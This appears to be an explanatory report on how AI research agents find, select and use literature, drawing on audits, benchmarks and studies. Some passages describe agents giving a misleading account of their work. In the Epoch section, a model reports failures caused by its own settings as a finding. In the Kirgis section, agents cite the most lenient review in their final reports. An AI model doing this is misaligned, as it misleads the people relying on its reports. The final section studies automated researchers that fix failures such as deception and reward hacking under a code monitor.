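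An audit can show more than a log if the auditor knows where each answer is. Suzgun and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* to test six models with web search. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the study, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, based on recent BBC News reports. Since each question came from one article, the researchers could compare what a model had retrieved with the text that contained the answer.

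Four of the six models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and together the six gave 1,497 wrong answers. Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, one of the six tested, classified the cause of each error by vote. In 38.8% of errors, the search returned nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the model found a source on the right topic, but its details differed from those in the BBC article. The remaining 28.5% occurred after retrieval, for example because the model misinterpreted the text or confused the timeline.

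The middle group is hard to interpret. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language reports gave 10–12%. A model that relied on those reports chose a different source, but not necessarily a worse one. Failure to find the right source accounts for 71.5% of the errors if all such cases are included, and 38.8% if none are. The classification is also approximate, because the three models that assigned causes all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. In 9.4% of cases each chose a different cause, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was used.

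Another version of the test put a false detail into each question and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 did best, with 70% correct, and GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above chance. These results matter for open briefs too, because a user may be wrong about the cause of a problem, and an assistant that accepts the user's explanation will search for sources that fit it.

The percentages may not apply to research, because news questions are about a specific fact and usually have one short answer. But an auditor could use the same method for research by choosing a paper known to have helped a project, then checking whether an assistant's search returned it, whether the assistant opened it and whether it affected the resulting plan. This would extend the stage scores described earlier to what the assistant does with a paper after choosing it.

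### What Anthropic's testers noticed

An audit that scores only whether answers are correct can miss poor source choices, because a weak page may still contain the right fact. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, gives an example from a commercial product in which a lead agent plans the research and delegates parts of it to other agents that search in parallel. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank highly in search engines) over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

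The agents seem to have treated a high position in the results as a sign of quality. This is a fault of selection if better sources were on the same page of results, and partly one of exposure if they were further down. Anthropic added advice on judging source quality to the agents' instructions and reports that this helped, but gives no before-and-after figures. It presents the content farms as a problem that people noticed and automated tests had missed, even though its automated grader scored source quality, including whether an agent preferred primary sources.

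Testers and developers also saw agents search badly and stop too late. Some agents wrote long, specific queries that returned few results. Others kept going when they already had enough results, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. One early version started 50 agents for a simple query. When the lead agent's instructions were vague, the other agents duplicated work. For example, when three agents were asked to research the semiconductor shortage, two both investigated current supply chains while the third studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis.

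Anthropic responded by telling agents to start with short, broad queries and by setting limits on effort:

| Type of request | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 | No set number |

Limits like these prevent the worst waste, but unlike the stopping rules discussed earlier, they don't depend on what the search finds. The waste is also expensive. Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that determine the price) as ordinary chats, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many.

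Users sometimes complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was the queries, the choice of sources or the tools until they recorded each step of the agents' work. The developers say they monitor patterns in the agents' decisions without reading individual conversations, which protects privacy but makes it harder to judge whether a source suited the request. Academic research and educational material made up only about 7% of use, so most requests probably weren't like the biomedical brief.

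The account comes from the company that sells the product, describes models from 2025, and does not include how often each failure occurred. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but not that current assistants still fail in these ways.

### Two unpublished research questions

Case studies follow a few projects in much more detail and can show what happens to sources after an assistant has found them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The two papers' authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

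Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research problems, each for up to six days, with web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on model use. The first was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The second was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers, but their objections were specific enough for others to check.

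Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, so finding literature was not the main problem. The reviewers also said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, which means the agents had formed reasonable views of what the problems required. But much less of this reading appeared in the final papers. The agent's paper on personality cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original, and its paper on the detector cited 36, compared with 69. A short bibliography isn't a fault in itself, but Kirgis and colleagues also judged that the papers engaged with the literature only superficially.

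The detector paper shows that an agent can find the right source and still misjudge what it means for the project. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that the proposed test was either identical to one earlier method or a reduced version of another. The agent had clearly found the second method, because it wrote in its paper that it used that method's statistical test, but it did not recognise that its own contribution was no longer new. A score based on retrieved papers would have given it full credit for finding that source.

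The choice of data was a more serious weakness. For most of the detector project, the agent artificially altered real datasets to imitate changes over time. Its method scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nguyen pointed out that many datasets with real changes exist. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing detector when the original code was public. In the personality project, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". The reviewer, David Africa, suggested starting from an established set, such as the five broad traits that psychologists use, or from an earlier paper.

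Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent did find and use a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were too small and it again produced nothing new. Better data would therefore have answered one objection to the original paper, but the paper might still have failed.

The agents also weighed advice badly. They could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to their own reviewer agent. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Each also had a prepaid review from the tool the researchers considered strongest, but only one used it.

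### Stopping too early and spending too fast

In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit to an approach too quickly, so they told the agents to explore for a minimum time. The instruction made little difference. The agent on the personality project planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviewer agents had never recommended acceptance.

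GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It spent nearly all its money in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a full test of the one it chose. These agents could check their remaining time and money at any point, but they didn't adjust their plans accordingly.

This resembles leaving a patch too early or staying too long, but the agents were choosing between experiments, not papers. The study doesn't show whether more reading would have helped. In earlier runs without extended reasoning, the agents only skimmed the literature and wrote worse papers, while the main runs had thorough literature reviews but many of the same failures. This comparison is weak evidence because the researchers also changed the agents' instructions between the two sets of runs.

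Most of the reviewers' objections were not about source selection. The agents drew broad conclusions from small experiments and wrote papers that were hard to follow. They responded to negative reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work. Two projects are too few to show how common these failures are, but they show that a rejected paper is weak evidence of poor source selection unless someone has traced the reasons for the rejection.

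### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. This average covers too many kinds of work to measure source selection, but some of the individual failures are informative.

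The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs it was testing returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. A better search would not have helped, because it already had the evidence. It needed to ask whether its own set-up could have caused the result, as a careful reader would with a published experiment.

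The next round, in November, tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

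## Whether better reading goes with better research taste

In two projects, Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote literature reviews that impressed the reviewers, then wrote papers that the reviewers rejected. So good reading doesn't guarantee good research, but two projects are too few to show whether they usually go together.

Choosing sources can reasonably be seen either as part of research taste or as a separate skill that taste draws on. On the first view, deciding that a paper deserves an hour and deciding that an experiment deserves a week both require a sense of what matters to the problem. An evaluator could then use source selection, which takes minutes to score, as an early sign of taste, which may take months to show. On the second view, someone can get the literature from a colleague or a search engine, read all of it, and still have no idea what to try next.

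If choosing sources is part of research taste, models that choose better papers should also propose better research, even among models of similar general ability. Training that improves one should also improve the other. If choosing sources is a separate skill, either can improve without the other. A model that is given a better reader's list should then do about as well as a model of equal taste that compiled the list itself.

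The two views disagree only about whether models use the same judgment to choose papers and to choose experiments. A simple correlation across models can't settle this, because newer and larger models tend to do everything better. An experiment in which better papers lead to better ideas can't settle it either, because both views accept that reading is useful.

### Comparing proposals with the papers of 2026

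IdeaTaste, released in November 2026, measures reading and research taste in the same agents. Zhong and colleagues had agents running on six language models search the literature of four fields as it stood at the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals. The fields were machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that people in the same fields released between January and August 2026.

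Citation matching measures whether the proposals and the papers draw on the same earlier work. The overlap between two reference lists is their intersection over union, which *AutoResearchBench* uses for its Wide questions. If a proposal cites 10 papers, a 2026 paper cites 20 and they share three, the overlap is 3/27, or 0.11. Each proposal is scored by its overlap with the closest 2026 paper, and each 2026 paper by its overlap with the closest proposal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. Proposals that all cite sensibly but cover only a small part of the field score well on the first average and badly on the second.

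For idea matching, a language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decides under each heading whether any of them matches. A match counts for more under a heading where matches are rare. The weight of a heading is −log₂(p), where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper under that heading. In machine-learning systems, p is 0.43 for motivation and 0.04 for approach, which gives weights of 1.2 and 4.6. A shared approach therefore counts almost four times as much as a shared motivation.

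Even researchers in one field rarely cite the same papers or have the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against each other to get a human level for comparison. Averaged over the four fields, it is 18.6% for citations and 12.3% for ideas. The models reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas.

Some of this shortfall has nothing to do with taste. Researchers working in 2026 could respond to new models and to one another's latest results, while the agents could search only papers published by the end of 2025. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the later papers, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models. Each set of proposals was also smaller than the set of human papers, although enlarging some sets by up to 17 times raised the scores only slightly. The difference between 26% and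 18% is weak evidence that the models are better at reading than at proposing research, because the two scores measure different things on different scales.

The results for single headings are more informative. In machine-learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an assigned topic matched 1.8% of the human papers on their problem, compared with a human level of 28.3%. It matched 0.1% on approach (human level 4.0%) and 0.04% on research plan (human level 7.2%). Its proposals were furthest from the human papers on how to carry out the work.

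### What a direction changed

Zhong and colleagues ran each model under four conditions. Some agents were told only the field, while others got an assigned topic, a map of the field's most common tasks and methods, or a topic together with the proposals of earlier agents. The table shows averages over the four fields for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Citation diversity is high when proposals cite enough papers and don't keep citing the same ones. Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's content that similar proposals don't repeat.

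| | Citation diversity | Citation matching | Idea diversity | Idea matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | 11.5% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 1.3% |
| Assigned topic | 34.5% | 5.5% | 66.7% | 1.9% |
| Topic and peers' proposals | 38.1% | 5.9% | 68.7% | 1.9% |
| Human papers of 2026 | 17.1% | 18.6% | 86.1% | 12.3% |

Assigning a topic tripled the diversity of citations and doubled the diversity of ideas. Idea matching also rose, but only from 11% to 16% of the human level. The map came last on citation matching in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and field.

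The experiment barely tested better reading, because the agents' reading became much wider but not much closer to what researchers read. The results are therefore only weak evidence that better reading does little for ideas. Assigning a topic also changes the proposal directly, whatever the agent reads, so the comparison shows the effect of giving a direction but can't isolate the effect of the papers.

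The agents could work on the same subjects as researchers and still propose different ideas. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that saw their peers' proposals covered nearly all of the researchers' tasks and methods, weighted by how common they were, but only about half of the pairings of task and method. That was twice the coverage of agents with no direction, yet idea matching hardly changed.

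Some networks, for example, use only some of their parts, called experts, for each piece of text, and loading an expert that isn't already in fast memory causes delays. A 2026 paper describes fine-tuning the component that picks the experts so that it reuses recent ones. One Qwen proposal was the same idea. Another would leave the network unchanged and predict which experts it will need, so that they can be loaded in advance. This second proposal counts as a miss on approach, although it might work just as well. Idea matching gives no credit for a good solution that nobody published, just as an answer key made from one paper's citations gives no credit for a good source that the paper didn't cite.

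### Checking the scores against expert ratings

To find out whether matching has anything to do with quality, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing their origin. Half were proposals and half were 2026 papers. The table gives each model's citation matching averaged over all fields and conditions, its idea matching averaged over the fields when agents could see peers' proposals, and the reviewers' overall rating on a scale of 0 to 100:

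| | Citation matching | Idea matching | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.9% | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.2% | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 5.1% | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0% | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6% | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Human papers of 2026 | 18.6% | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Idea matching ranks the models in almost the opposite order to the reviewers. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest rating from the reviewers. It may have matched more ideas because its proposals were more general, as a broadly worded problem or motivation is easier to match than a specific one. Whatever the reason, a low idea-matching score alone doesn't show that a model has poor taste.

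Citation matching does better, because it at least puts Llama last. We would expect that if good reading were a sign of taste, but also if Llama were simply weaker at everything. The other five models all score between 4.7% and 5.2%, and among them citation matching is little help in predicting the rating. The ratings are also rough, since each model contributed only 16 proposals, with two reviews each.

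Individual proposals that matched a human paper also got only slightly higher overall ratings on average than those that matched none (39.2 against 37.9). Reviewers did, however, think the matched proposals more likely to succeed (54.2 against 46.6). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions, not opportunities that researchers overlooked. The ratings for expected success support this, but they may favour the human papers, whose abstracts usually describe work that has already succeeded. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so they could often guess what they were rating.

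Zhong and colleagues use "taste" descriptively, to mean how well agents anticipate a community's choices. The agents' taste is poor by that definition. The reviewers' ratings are more relevant to whether better readers have better ideas, but six models are too few to answer that question.

### Forecasts with and without the agent's reading

rTaste (Kanke, October 2026) makes a more direct comparison by taking away an agent's reading and checking whether its judgment gets worse. Agents running on six models each received one of seven recent papers on language processing, along with its code. They could search the literature, and each proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold that the result should pass and estimated the probability that it would. It then ranked the five by how much they deserved to be run. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments,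 including those ranked last, and completed 412.

Kanke then had a fresh copy of the same model make its own forecasts from the written plans and the original paper, without the code, the search tool or the first agent's reasoning. The Brier score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an experiment that passes scores 0.09.

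The agents scored 0.192 and the copies about 0.198. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 in the copies' favour, so the agents' own reading and search did not measurably improve their forecasts. Both did better than a forecaster who gave every experiment the average pass rate, which would score 0.240. The average forecast of all six models without search scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents.

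The reading may still have been useful. Each plan had to name the closest earlier work and be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so it probably contained much of what the proposing agent had learned, and the copy could use that. As Kanke notes, the design may have produced part of the result. The experiment shows only that reading added little beyond the plan, and leaves open whether reading made the plan better.

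Kanke also had the six models each list ten obvious follow-up experiments after seeing only the paper, without any search. Of the agents' experiments, 44% matched something on these lists, so the agents could have proposed nearly half of them without reading anything else. The literature search may have contributed to the other 56%, but the code or longer thought may equally have contributed.

The agents' rankings were no more impressive. Three model auditors judged each finished experiment, and the agent's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the agents tended to write the most obvious experiment first and then rank it highest. Their top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the one they wrote first, with an interval from −8 to 15, which is consistent with a useful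 advantage or none. The study also has no human baseline, and the auditors judged the experiments after seeing the outcomes.

### Taste tests that hold the reading fixed

Some tests of taste don't involve choosing sources. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models a summary of a project and two possible next steps, one that the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. For the biomedical search agent described at the start, the project's authors wanted to add tools for following citations and judging the reliability of sources. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

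The test has 80 such pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% from guessing. They chose the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. In a small pilot, ten people picked the authors' direction in 61.1% of 95 answers, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%.

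Agreement with the authors is a doubtful measure of taste. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer to the project's own description, so a program that always picked the closer text would score 80%, better than any model. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat the authors' choices as reference points, not right answers. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark similarly compares models' judgments of AI-safety proposals with experts' preferences. Neither score depends on finding sources, so running the same models on a test of that ability, such as INSPIRE, would show whether the two abilities go together.

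Jaffe and Sherburn measure something more practical in TasteVal. The model gets a research problem, such as fine-tuning a model, and 40 hours on one graphics processor to reach the best score it can. It only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same one for every model tested, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as how efficiently the model uses the processor. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

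Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the problem is fixed, multipliers can rise without models getting better at choosing sources. For instance, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A model that learned the experts' habit would raise its multiplier without reading more papers.

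The literature still matters in these tasks, whether a model looks it up or remembers it from training. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most solutions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 combined several published techniques, as did 72% of the human experts' solutions. TasteVal may therefore reward knowing the right techniques, but it doesn't record where that knowledge came from.

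Two side experiments address the question more directly. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to write a minimum amount of thinking between experiments. It searched the literature much more widely, and its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. But it also began to predict results and set rules for abandoning an experiment, so even if the improvement is real, it can't all be attributed to the reading.

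In the other, they hid the scoring method, so the models had to find their own test data. Opus 5.0 often picked public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Choosing a dataset was part of the research here, and Opus 5.0, the better researcher, seems to have done it better. However, both models' multipliers fell by similar amounts, to 49% and 40% of their usual level. With only four tasks, this can't show that the better choice of data helped.

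### Training taste on citations

If the same judgment underlies both abilities, training a model to recognise good papers should help it produce good ideas. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something like this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They first trained models to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers had more citations, using 720,341 pairs matched by field and period. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model also improved on papers from 2025, after the training period, and at predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores.

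They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model, which proposes a follow-up idea from the title and abstract of one paper. The model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared them in pairs, and each idea received a reward equal to its share of wins. Three other language models compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training. They chose the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time.

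Much of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge without the citation training, the win rate was still 73.0%. For papers published after the training period, the win rate was 83.0% with the trained judge and 70.5% with the untrained one. So learning which papers get cited did help, by 8.5 to 12.5 percentage points, if the three model judges rated the ideas accurately. Nobody carried out any of the ideas to check, and judges biased towards the same fashionable topics as the citation data would also prefer ideas that mention them.

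The result fits either view. Deciding from an abstract which paper will matter more resembles deciding what to read, and training on that task carried over to ideas. But the ideas improved while the reading stayed fixed at one abstract, as we would expect if reading and taste were separate. The citation judge also has no information about the project. It learns which paper most people will cite, whereas an assistant with an open brief needs the paper that will help one team. Kim and colleagues' labels could be used to test whether the citation judge is better than its untrained version at picking out the papers that researchers had found useful. If it is, a general sense of importance would be helping with source selection.

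*GIANTS* (2026) gives a clearer example of ideas improving with the reading held fixed. A model receives the earlier papers that a later paper built on and tries to predict the later paper's insight. The score measures how similar the prediction is to the real insight. On test cases with unfamiliar earlier papers, a small model trained for the task had average scores between 5.50 and 6.15 across nine subjects, while Gemini 3 Pro's averages were between 3.77 and 4.99. Since both models received the same papers, the difference came from how they used them.

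### Changing the papers a model reads

Varying what a model reads while holding everything else constant shows what the reading contributes. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They had ten open-weight models write 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. For each idea, the model got either the topic alone or the topic with the titles and abstracts of eight papers.

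Five methods chose the papers. The first took papers similar to the topic, and the second took the most cited ones. The third combined similarity, shared technical terms, and how often other papers cited two works together. The fourth began with a central paper and added its references, and the fifth followed chains of citations forwards and backwards in time.

Every method lowered the diversity of ideas written from the same eight papers, by 5.6% to 17.9% compared with ideas written without papers. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods raised diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. A set of papers thus narrows a model's ideas to one area, and a different set moves them to another. Average quality and novelty differed much less, and no method was best throughout. Ideas from the most cited papers had the highest average quality, 5.9 on a scale of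 1 to 10.

Because only the papers changed, this result shows that the choice of papers affects which ideas a model has. It doesn't show how much a model's ideas improve when the papers are better. All five methods chose papers on the topic, so no model had a bad reading list, and none had a list chosen by an expert. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the quality of the ideas, and on a sample of 20 its scores correlated only weakly (0.31) with those of three doctoral students. Averaging thousands of scores reduces random error, but not a consistent difference between the model's scores and a researcher's judgment.

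Better models may need the literature at least as much as weaker ones. When Wang and colleagues compared models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, the average quality of ideas written without papers fell by 0.34 points, while that of ideas written with papers fell by only 0.09, so the quality advantage of having papers grew. The advantage in diversity disappeared, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without papers.

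The order of the papers mattered as well. To see which papers influenced an idea, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the text of the idea changed. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all the main parts. Even after shuffling, the paper in first place had 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. An agent that puts a weak paper at the top of its reading list may therefore end up with a different idea, even if it has all the right papers.

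*Dolphin* (2025), which describes an earlier research agent, reports a much larger effect from a smaller test. When the system searched by topic alone for papers on classifying 3D objects, it also found papers on detecting objects and completing partial scans, which use different designs and misled the model. Filtering out such papers was part of a change that raised the number of novel ideas from 8 of 20 to 19 of 20. The test covered only 20 ideas on one task, and novel ideas are not necessarily good. But the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results suggests that removing plainly unsuitable papers may matter more than choosing among suitable ones.

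Ajith and colleagues tested something close to expert-chosen reading. They gave models the papers that had most influenced a real later paper and asked them to write that paper's title and abstract. Another model rated how similar each attempt was to the original, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, while submitting one of the influential papers as the answer scored 4.31. Having the researchers' own sources therefore did not bring GPT-5 close to their idea.

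The choice of model made more difference than additional reading. With the same papers, GPT-4o averaged 4.71, almost a full point below GPT-5. Letting GPT-5 search the whole earlier literature raised its score by only 0.22, to 5.86. A search could add little, though, because the model already had the most important papers. The test had no condition in which the model got random papers or none, so it can't show how much those papers contributed.

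Ajith and colleagues also had models simulate a year of research by choosing teams and references and then writing the papers. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones, even though their reference lists were more varied, so the narrowing must have happened mainly when the models turned their sources into ideas. This matches what Zhong and colleagues found when an assigned topic widened their agents' reading.

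Agents that search do produce ideas further from their starting papers, according to Tang and Yang (2026) in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, each from five starting papers, and measured how far each idea was from those papers in meaning, where 0 means no measured difference. Ideas from a model that only read the five papers averaged 0.265. Ideas from four agent systems that could search for more papers averaged between 0.313 and 0.382, and later human papers that cited the starting papers averaged 0.410. The agent systems also revised their ideas, debated them or ran tournaments between them, so the comparison doesn't show that searching caused the difference. It also doesn't show that the ideas were better, since a poor idea can be far from the literature.

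All these comparisons score the text of the ideas, not the results of experiments that tested them. The alignment researchers in the next section took the literature review away from agents that do run their experiments, which is a cruder change but has a more meaningful outcome. To tell the two views apart, an evaluator could also have several models each compile a reading list for the same brief, then have every model write proposals from every list. If good readers have better taste, they should write better proposals even from another model's list. If they only supply better material, any model should write better proposals from their lists, and the good readers themselves should have no further advantage.

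### Evidence from human scientists

The best-known evidence on human researchers comes from their reference lists. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined which journals were cited together in each of 17.9 million papers. Papers with mostly familiar journal pairings and some unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited. Zhong and colleagues cite this work as one reason for comparing both references and ideas.

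The pattern is consistent with good reading being a sign of good research, but it can't show that one leads to the other, or that adding an unusual source makes a paper better. Authors finish their reference lists after they have had the idea, so a good idea that connects two fields will produce an unusual list, whatever led to the idea. Experienced researchers with large networks may also read more widely and attract more citations for reasons unrelated to their reading. Pandey and colleagues' survey of authors also showed that reference lists leave out some of the work that inspired a paper.

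To find out whether better reading improves people's research taste, a study would have to assign some people to read and others not to. All 24 of Jaffe and Sherburn's experts read up on the literature before starting, which makes for a stronger human baseline but leaves no comparison group. If half the experts on each problem had skipped this step, the difference between the groups would have estimated how much the reading helped. With so few people and such varied tasks, only a large effect would have been detectable.

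## What automated alignment research shows about finding sources

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates experiments meant to make another model safer. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described a system of these agents, and what happened when they removed its literature review, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They also published the study under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

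### From a survey to a trained model

Each run of the system tries to fix one of ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) or complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Four librarian agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, first search the web and write a shared survey. One covers general methods of safety training, and another covers methods for the specific failure. A third looks at why the failure arises and how to measure it, and the fourth looks at recent work in neighbouring areas. Nobody gives them a list of papers, so within these areas their task resembles an open brief.

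Each survey entry is a short guide to reproducing a method. It explains the main idea, when the method should help, what the training optimises, and the steps and settings to use. The librarians read the survey before adding to it, which helps them avoid duplicates.

Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods. Before it knows the result, it writes up its first choice as a short paper with at least five references. Once a monitor approves the code, the AAR trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the AAR posts the result on a forum the other four can read.

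The AARs can also add to the survey as they learn what they need. During the sycophancy run, one AAR added an entry on using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, which helps a model keep its general abilities during training. The AAR wrote that this would suit a small model whose abilities were close to the minimum the rules allowed.

The score for each benchmark, called headroom closed, is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

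Headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The total is the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on each benchmark. For example, closing 60%, 30% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks gives a total of 26%, and failing to improve on even one of them gives a total of zero.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the headroom (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best AAR method beat the best human one. That comparison gives the AARs an advantage, because their result is the best of about 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

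### Removing the literature review

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with some parts removed. They compared the best score among the first 150 methods in each run:

| Forum | Internet | Literature survey | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes, written before the run | 29.4% |
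| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

They conclude that the survey added nearly nine points, the difference between the last two rows. Neither run had internet access, because an AAR with web search could have done its own review. The forum's gain of about six points comes from the first two rows, where both runs had internet access. The two comparisons therefore start from different baselines, 29.4% and 23.3%, so they don't show whether the survey mattered more than the forum.

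The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Compared with the full system, the run with neither internet nor survey lost only 2.6 points. The run with a survey but no internet did 6.1 points better than the full system, which is why Chen and colleagues detected no loss from removing internet access. Web searches may have distracted the AARs, but chance is a simpler explanation. The comparison uses one run per condition, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps between conditions. They call the findings suggestive, but even that may be too strong for a difference of nine points.

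Repeating the test would be affordable. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, about nine runs with the survey and nine without would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.7 points. Chen and colleagues put the model cost of one AAR at roughly $4 an hour, so 18 full runs with five AARs each would cost about $17,000, plus the cost of graphics processors.

Even a reliable difference would show only that having a survey helps, not that choosing its papers well helps. The same kind of librarian produced every survey from the same instructions, and no run had a survey of randomly chosen papers, the most cited papers or papers picked by an expert. The survey also turned each paper into a recipe, which may have helped the AARs as much as the choice of papers. The AARs without a survey could still use what Claude Opus 4.8 had learned in training, which surely included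 the best-known methods. A test of source selection would keep the survey's format and length the same and vary only the papers in it.

Another experiment on sycophancy suggests how much a single source might matter. When the AARs could train the model only by having it imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the headroom, even though they could use almost any data. When they could also use self-distillation, which trains the model to match the outputs of a copy of itself, this rose to 18.7%. With no such restrictions, they reached 26.4%. A paper introducing self-distillation could therefore add about 14 percentage points for an agent that didn't know about the method, while a paper on better training data might add almost nothing.

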